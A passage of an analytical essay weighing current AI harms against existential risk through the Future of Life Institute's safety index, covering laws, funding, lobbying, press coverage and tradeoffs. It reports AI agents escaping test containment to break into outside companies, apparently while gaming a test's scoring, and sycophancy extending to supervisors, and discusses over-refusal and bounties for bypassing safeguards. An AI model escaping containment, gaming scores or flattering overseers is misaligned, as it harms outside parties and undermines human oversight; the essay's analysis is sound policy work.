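| What companies must do | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents | Have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and remind children to take breaks |

SB 243 and SB 53 show that a legislature can act on both current harms and catastrophic risk in one session. SB 243 might still have been stronger without SB 53. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots and another that would have limited how employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. He objected that the bills were too broad and didn't argue that extinction mattered more. Industry opposition is a more plausible obstacle to such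 bills than a rival bill about catastrophe.

The agenda in Washington has since moved towards the most advanced systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would each create a regulator with power to block dangerous models. The White House has also given developers of advanced AI until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Passing any of the three bills would leave stronger state laws in place. But staff and committee time are limited, and if Congress spends the next year on model licensing while bills on hiring discrimination wait, the critics will have a better case than in 2023.

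Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argued in *Mapping the Individual, Social and Biospheric Impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) that leading international initiatives, including Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, had overemphasised technical safety and catastrophic risk. To show what this emphasis left out, they sorted harms to individuals, society and the natural world into 14 categories. These include the exploitation of workers and the use of natural resources, both of which the Future of Life Institute's Current Harms domain also omits.

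Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit can be expected to concentrate on global dangers, much as climate summits discuss warming more than habitat loss. That reply works less well for some of the missing harms, such as companies in rich countries hiring people in poorer ones to label disturbing material, which is also an international problem. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues are convincing about what the summits neglected, but they don't establish that worry about extinction caused the neglect. Governments that want investment have their own reasons to avoid talking about labour and electricity.

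### Money and research

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that people who work on current harms complain that those worried about extinction have been better organised and better at recruiting students and placing sympathisers in influential jobs. The second group disputes that there is an imbalance. The two groups also disagree about how much they compete for the same resources.

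The available funding figures don't settle whether attention to current harms takes attention from existential risk, or the reverse. In November 2023, six months after executives and researchers signed the extinction statement, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, with priorities such as democratic rights and workers. In October 2025 another coalition of foundations promised $500 million over five years for similar aims. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of work on existential risk from AI, said in early 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on one round of technical safety grants.

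These sums cover different periods, and some are pledges while others are planned grants, so adding them up would be misleading. Still, they make it hard to believe that talk of extinction made funding for work on current harms disappear. Swoboda and colleagues similarly point to continued funding for AI ethics organisations and to Google searches on the subject, which had held steady or grown by 2023.

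Funding for current harms can grow even as its share of total funding shrinks. Suppose funding for current harms rises from $80 million to $120 million a year while funding for existential risk rises from $20 million to $80 million. Work on current harms now has 50% more money, but its share of the total has fallen from 80% to 60%. Someone who says the share fell and someone who says the amount rose would both be right. To show that existential risk took money from current harms, one would also need to know how much funders would have given to current harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

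Counting research papers is no easier, because a method for finding out why a model gave an answer may help to detect both discrimination and deception. Different counters could class a paper on such a method as work on current harms or on existential risk. The Future of Life Institute's count of safety publications has no counterpart for bias or privacy.

### What companies gain, and what they oppose

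Companies may gain investment and influence from talk of extinction, as the Nature editorial argued. Their warnings didn't always lead them to accept stricter rules. In June 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation.

But if companies mainly wanted to draw regulators' attention to extinction risk, they would probably welcome laws against catastrophic risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed one such bill in California, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to reduce their lobbying against state AI safety laws. Four companies have also weakened their pledges to pause.

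This lobbying is strong evidence that the companies don't want to be regulated for catastrophic risk, but weaker evidence that they gain nothing from talking about it. A company might reasonably welcome the talk and fight a law, since talk costs little and a law can be expensive. The critics' argument depends on the more specific claim that talk of extinction helps companies escape responsibility for current harms.

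Companies accused of current harms show little sign of using talk of superintelligence to deflect criticism. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images in 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. OpenAI has disputed the facts alleged in lawsuits over users' suicides, and the Future of Life Institute told it to be less adversarial towards alleged victims.

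Companies also differ too much for one motive to explain them all. The institute found Anthropic, which often talks about catastrophe, relatively supportive of safety laws for a US company. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, dismissed much of the talk about future AI as speculative and said that current problems deserved full attention. Meta could use that position to resist rules on advanced models, just as another company could use talk of extinction to resist rules on privacy. It makes sense to judge a company by the laws it supports and the harms it fixes rather than by which dangers its executives discuss.

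### What reporters took from the index

Press coverage of the Future of Life Institute's index is a small test of whether existential risk takes attention from the index's other topics. Reporters could choose which of the index's six domains to cover, and the institute's December 2025 press release led with companies falling short of their public commitments.

Existential risk dominated two of three news reports from that month. The headline of Fortune's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) called the whole index "an existential safety index". The headline of the Independent's *'Most harmful' AI revealed in new safety study* suggested current harms, but the subheading and opening were about existential and catastrophic risk, and psychosis linked to AI got half a sentence further down. The third report, the Los Angeles Times's *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts* (Lee,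 2025), began with suicides and cyberattacks before turning to weapons and the overthrow of governments.

In July 2026 the companies' retreat from their safety pledges got more attention. Axios led with it, as did WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Those pledges mostly concern catastrophic risk, but they belong to the Safety Frameworks domain. A report by the news agency AFP, which Digital Journal published as *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) and NDTV also carried, had a general headline and opened with the industry's failure on "existential" threats. Only Krishan's newsletter put a Current Harms indicator, military use, in its headline.

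Seven reports are too few to measure anything precisely, and another selection might look different, but none of the seven headlines mentioned bias, privacy or misinformation. One reason may be that every company did badly on Existential Safety, which makes a simple and alarming story, while the Current Harms grades vary more and need explaining.

Current harms also helped the institute convey the rest of its message. Max Tegmark told Kulp that reports of teenage suicides and major cyberattacks had made people realise "this isn't the future we're talking about—it's now". He was using harm that had already happened to make the whole subject feel urgent. The article mentioned allegations that chatbots had encouraged suicides, but it did not give any company's grade for Current Harms.

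## Where the two aims help each other and where they conflict

In his remark, Tegmark assumes that today's suicides and cyberattacks are connected to losing control of AI later. Some links between current harms and loss of control are well documented, while others depend on many speculative steps. The two aims can also conflict, because some precautions against catastrophe harm people who use AI now.

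### How small harms could add up

Most accounts of existential risk from AI end in one sudden event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this decisive risk. The best-known example is Bostrom's superintelligent machine, whose only goal is to make paperclips and which kills everyone so that nobody can switch it off. The second type, accumulative risk, builds up through many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

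Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040:

1. Propaganda and fakes made with AI spread until people can hardly hold a rational public debate.
2. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.
3. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents, and financial markets crash.
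4. People who no longer trust the news or their governments riot, while governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate.
5. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

On this view, a deepfake harms its victim and also leaves society slightly less able to withstand the next shock. Kasirzadeh accepts that some present harms have no existential implications. Someone who cared about present harms only because they can contribute to collapse would therefore have little reason to help a single job applicant rejected by a biased program.

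The last step of the scenario is the hardest to believe, because civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. That explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent, and the same connections also let less damaged countries help the others. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, which is much more plausible because it only requires the harms to add up to a catastrophe that humanity might survive.

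It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from accumulation. An attack that cut off power on three continents would be a disaster in any society. For the hypothesis to hold, a society weakened by distrust and unemployment must fail to recover from an attack that a healthier one would survive. This seems likely for some attacks, but nobody knows how many.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and proposes that separate bodies monitor each sector and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Such monitoring would be useful even if the hypothesis were false. But Kasirzadeh doesn't specify where the critical threshold lies, so a grader can't tell whether another million deepfakes would bring a collapse closer.

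### Pathways from today's AI

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traced more specific routes. An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to, but need not be one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, since it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

| What starts the pathway | What could happen next | Which existential risk rises |
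|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states becomes an AI arms race | Developers cut corners on safety | Loss of control of advanced AI |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks worsen relations between states | Great powers go to war | Nuclear and biological weapons |
| Social media algorithms spread false claims and deepen divisions | People ignore health advice, and politicians can't agree on policy | Pandemics and climate change |
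| Governments use AI to watch their citizens | Governments gain power faster than the law can limit it | A repressive regime that lasts indefinitely |
| Malicious people use AI in biology | Designing a dangerous pathogen becomes easier | An engineered pandemic |
| Companies use large amounts of energy to train models | Carbon emissions rise | Climate change |

How much a risk factor matters depends on the size of the risk it increases:

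Added risk = existing risk × proportional increase

Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the next century. If an arms race raised that risk by a tenth, it would add 1 in 100. If misinformation raised some other risk of 1 in 1,000 by a tenth, it would add 1 in 10,000. The first increase is a hundred times the second, although both risks grow by the same proportion.

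Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also thought that relations between states deserved particular attention, because they affect five of the six sources of risk in their diagram. They called such deductions "speculative at best", and they set aside the ways AI could reduce existential risk. The pathways therefore can't show whether AI makes a pandemic more dangerous overall, because algorithms spread false claims about vaccines but other AI tools could help to design vaccines.

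Most of these routes involve governments or the whole industry, so they are hard to include in one company's grade. A company decides how to lobby and whether to cut corners, but the Future of Life Institute already grades that conduct outside its Current Harms domain.

### Flattery as a failure of training

Sycophancy, or flattery and excessive agreement, links harm to users more directly to problems of control. OpenAI told the institute that in 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update after finding it "overly flattering or agreeable".

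Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to an honest one in six cases out of ten. A model trained only to get the best ratings would learn to flatter every time, because raters are always more likely to prefer the flattering answer. The developers would end up with a model that pleases people when they wanted a helpful one.

Sycophancy can hurt users now, since a person in despair or losing touch with reality may need someone to disagree with them. One of the 2026 reviewers connected sycophancy with psychosis and suicide. It also matters for control, because an AI system may have learned to please the people who supervise it. A sycophantic system that checked its own company's safety work might report that all was well because its supervisors hoped to hear that.

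GPT-4o's flattery is only modest evidence about future systems. Seeking approval is very different from seeking power, and OpenAI was able to restore the earlier version. But a rollback depends on someone noticing the problem, which would be harder if the model had learned to hide it.

According to the institute, Anthropic's 2026 version of the document that sets out Claude's intended values no longer makes helpfulness a core part of Claude's personality, to avoid sycophancy.

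The index has no separate indicator for sycophancy. The closest is the test of whether models lie under pressure, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored best (9.9, where lower is better) and Mistral's model scored worst (58.6). A sycophancy test would be useful to people on both sides because it would reveal a danger to users and a weakness in how companies train their models.

### Break-ins by the laboratories' own agents

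In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI reported that it found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

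These cases are current harms, because the agents intruded into the organisations' systems. They are also warnings about control, because the agents went beyond where their developers meant them to work. But the agents were taking security tests, and people had failed to contain them properly, so the cases are better evidence of weak containment than of AI systems with hostile aims. METR thought OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. As with sycophancy, the agents seem to have pursued a good score in ways their developers didn't intend.

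The break-ins became known after the institute had stopped collecting evidence, so they didn't affect the July grades. One of Anthropic's three models was Opus 4.7, whose benchmark results had helped the company earn the best grade for Current Harms.

The next edition could count the break-ins in several places. Alibaba's ROME agent probed internal networks without instruction, and the institute listed this under Current Harms. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage. The institute listed that case in two domains, as part of Anthropic's record of incidents and, under Information Sharing, as an example of its public reporting.

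| Domain | What reviewers could grade after a break-in |
|---|---|
| Current Harms | The damage to the outside organisation and the company's response |
| Risk Assessment | Whether the company ran its tests safely |
| Existential Safety | Whether the company's monitoring noticed the agents and could stop them |
| Information Sharing | How quickly and fully the company told others |

If a break-in lowered a company's grade by one letter in Current Harms alone, its overall score would fall by 0.17. If it lowered the grades in the first three domains by one letter each, the score would fall by 0.5. Good reporting of the same incident could then offset 0.17 of that loss.

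Using one incident in several domains is reasonable if each domain grades a different fact about it. A company might contain its agents badly and still report the break-in within hours, and readers should know both. Reviewers would be double counting if they lowered three grades merely because the agents had escaped. The institute could prevent this by assigning each fact to one domain and publishing the overall score with and without the incident.

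### Remedies that can serve both aims

Outside audits could help with both kinds of harm. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for external evaluators with "employee-like access", and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could check how a chatbot treats suicidal users and whether anyone would notice an agent leaving its test environment. But if companies give them access only to security work, users will gain little. An index should therefore record what auditors may examine as well as whether a company has hired any.

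Incident reporting has a similar problem. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. The Future of Life Institute summarises the four kinds of event that count:

- A breach of model weights that causes death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control that causes death or injury.
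- A model deceiving its developers to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk.

A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot probably fits none of these. A break-in by an AI agent might not either, unless it injured someone or involved deceiving the developer. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. An index could give companies credit for reporting serious incidents that the law doesn't require them to report, which would make more cases of both kinds public.

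Whistleblower protection is broader, because staff may learn of any kind of danger. A protected way to report outside the company might have helped the OpenAI employees who flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the shooting. An engineer who saw an agent evading its controls could use the same channel. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblowing policies, and even the leading companies score at or near zero on standards for investigating complaints.

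Liability works better for current harms than for catastrophes. The New Mexico penalty against Meta was $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. Companies can expect to pay penalties like this, so they have a reason to avoid them. But a company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, and no lawsuit would be possible after human extinction. Liability can still reduce catastrophic risk if companies have to pay for smaller failures with the same cause. For example, if Hugging Face could recover its costs from OpenAI, OpenAI would have another reason to contain its agents.

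### Watching users and respecting their privacy

Anthropic uncovered the espionage campaign because it noticed suspicious activity on its service. It says the group tried to break into about thirty targets and succeeded with a few. It banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. A company that never examined how people used its models would probably have missed the campaign.

Monitoring also exposes innocent people's conversations, and mistakes matter more now that OpenAI has promised to refer users to the police more readily. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 other users. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, more than 99% of everyone flagged. Stored conversations can also leak. Security researchers found a DeepSeek database open to anyone, with over a million records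 that included users' chats.

The index could encourage companies to report too many users to the police, because missed attackers appear in the incident record but no indicator counts users who were wrongly reported. The institute could publish missed threats alongside the number of police referrals and the share that were false alarms.

### Closing or sharing model weights

Keeping a model's weights private may reduce the risk of catastrophe from misuse but increase the risk from concentrated power. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but has kept those of its newer Muse Spark private. Private weights make it harder for criminals to remove safeguards, and iAfrica reported that open models are generally more vulnerable to manipulation. But keeping weights private also leaves more power with the developer. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a few technology companies control the most capable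 AI, which increases inequality and helps to destabilise society.

The institute's grading sheets are inconsistent about Meta's change. The fine-tuning entry describes Muse Spark's weights as protected, but the user privacy entry appears to list Meta's leading model as available for private hosting. Both entries favour the company, and the second may be left over from Llama.

A better design would record the decision about publishing model weights only once and state its effects on misuse, privacy and outside research together. The grade could also depend on what the model can do, since publication can't be reversed but has little catastrophic downside unless the model can help someone make a weapon.

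### Refusing dangerous questions and helping researchers

The institute's virology test expects models to refuse laboratory help that the institute acknowledges is also useful for beneficial research. Yet, as on AIR-Bench, a model that refused everything would get the best possible score, even if it were useless to people developing vaccines. XSTest does penalise needless refusals, but its harmless prompts are much easier to tell from dangerous ones than harmless virology requests are.

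Suppose one model refuses 95 of 100 hazardous questions and 40 of 100 legitimate ones, while another refuses 85 and 5. A test of hazardous questions alone would favour the first. Publishing the results for both kinds of question would show that the first model's ten extra refusals of hazardous questions came with 35 extra refusals of legitimate ones. Some people would accept those 35 refusals to make a pandemic less likely, but they should be able to see how many legitimate questions are refused.

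Strict refusals may also frustrate honest users more than they stop determined attackers. Gray Swan's tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica. Someone planning an attack has good reason to keep trying after a refusal, whereas a researcher with a deadline may give up after two.

Giving approved users a less restrictive model can ease the conflict. Anthropic does this for US national security customers, whose Claude Gov models "refuse less" when handling classified material. A company could offer something similar to biology laboratories after verifying their identity. But small laboratories and researchers in poorer countries might find it harder to get approval, so an index that credits such a scheme should also record who can join it.

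### Delaying a release

Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after a preview for trusted partners. Such a delay gives testers time to find problems. The first users of a model like Mythos can also repair their software before attackers have the same tool, though everyone else has to wait for that help.

Early access also tends to go to organisations that are already powerful. The US National Security Agency was using a preview of Mythos in April, while the public had no access. A staged release can therefore reduce misuse while adding to the concentration of power that worries Kasirzadeh.

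Delaying some products can do a lot of harm. If a medical system would save 100 lives a month, a two-month delay would mean 200 more deaths. Counting lives alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by more than 1 in 5,000. Companies seldom know either number with much confidence, but if they leave out the deaths caused by waiting, every delay will seem harmless.

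The index has no indicator for the benefits people lose when a company delays a release. A company might gain credit for outside testing before release, while one that released a useful model quickly would get none for the model's benefits. The institute could publish how long each delay lasted, who had access and what the company fixed in the meantime. Giving credit for the fixes rather than the length of the delay would stop companies from presenting ordinary product delays as safety measures.

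### Choosing what to test

Staff and computing time spent on one test can't be used for another. Few companies disclose how they divide these resources, but their bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws, show some of their priorities. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI ran a bounty for GPT-5.5 from April to June 2026 that covered only biological risks. It offered $25,000 for the first method to get past the model's safeguards on all five test questions. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a comparable discovery, and the model-safety part of its programme also concerns biology. Neither scheme covers conversations in which a chatbot encourages self-harm.

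Meta's programme for its AI products pays up to $30,000 but covers only privacy and security problems. Companies can evidently use the same kind of incentive to address either catastrophic risk or current harm, so a company could attract outside help with one and very little with the other. This isn't enough to support the distraction argument, because OpenAI also runs mental-health tests before release.

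Bug bounties count towards Risk Assessment, which has six indicators, while the record of incidents is one of nine indicators in Current Harms. If indicators within each domain counted equally, improving the bounty would raise the overall score 1.5 times as much as an equal improvement in handling incidents. A company that wanted a better grade would have a reason to spend money on the bounty first, even if users in distress needed it more.

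The institute could add a survey question about how much staff time, computing power and prize money each company devotes to testing for each danger. Equal shares wouldn't necessarily be right, since testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon may need expensive laboratory work that isn't needed to test its replies to distressed users. Publishing the amounts beside the results would let readers see how thoroughly each company had investigated each danger.
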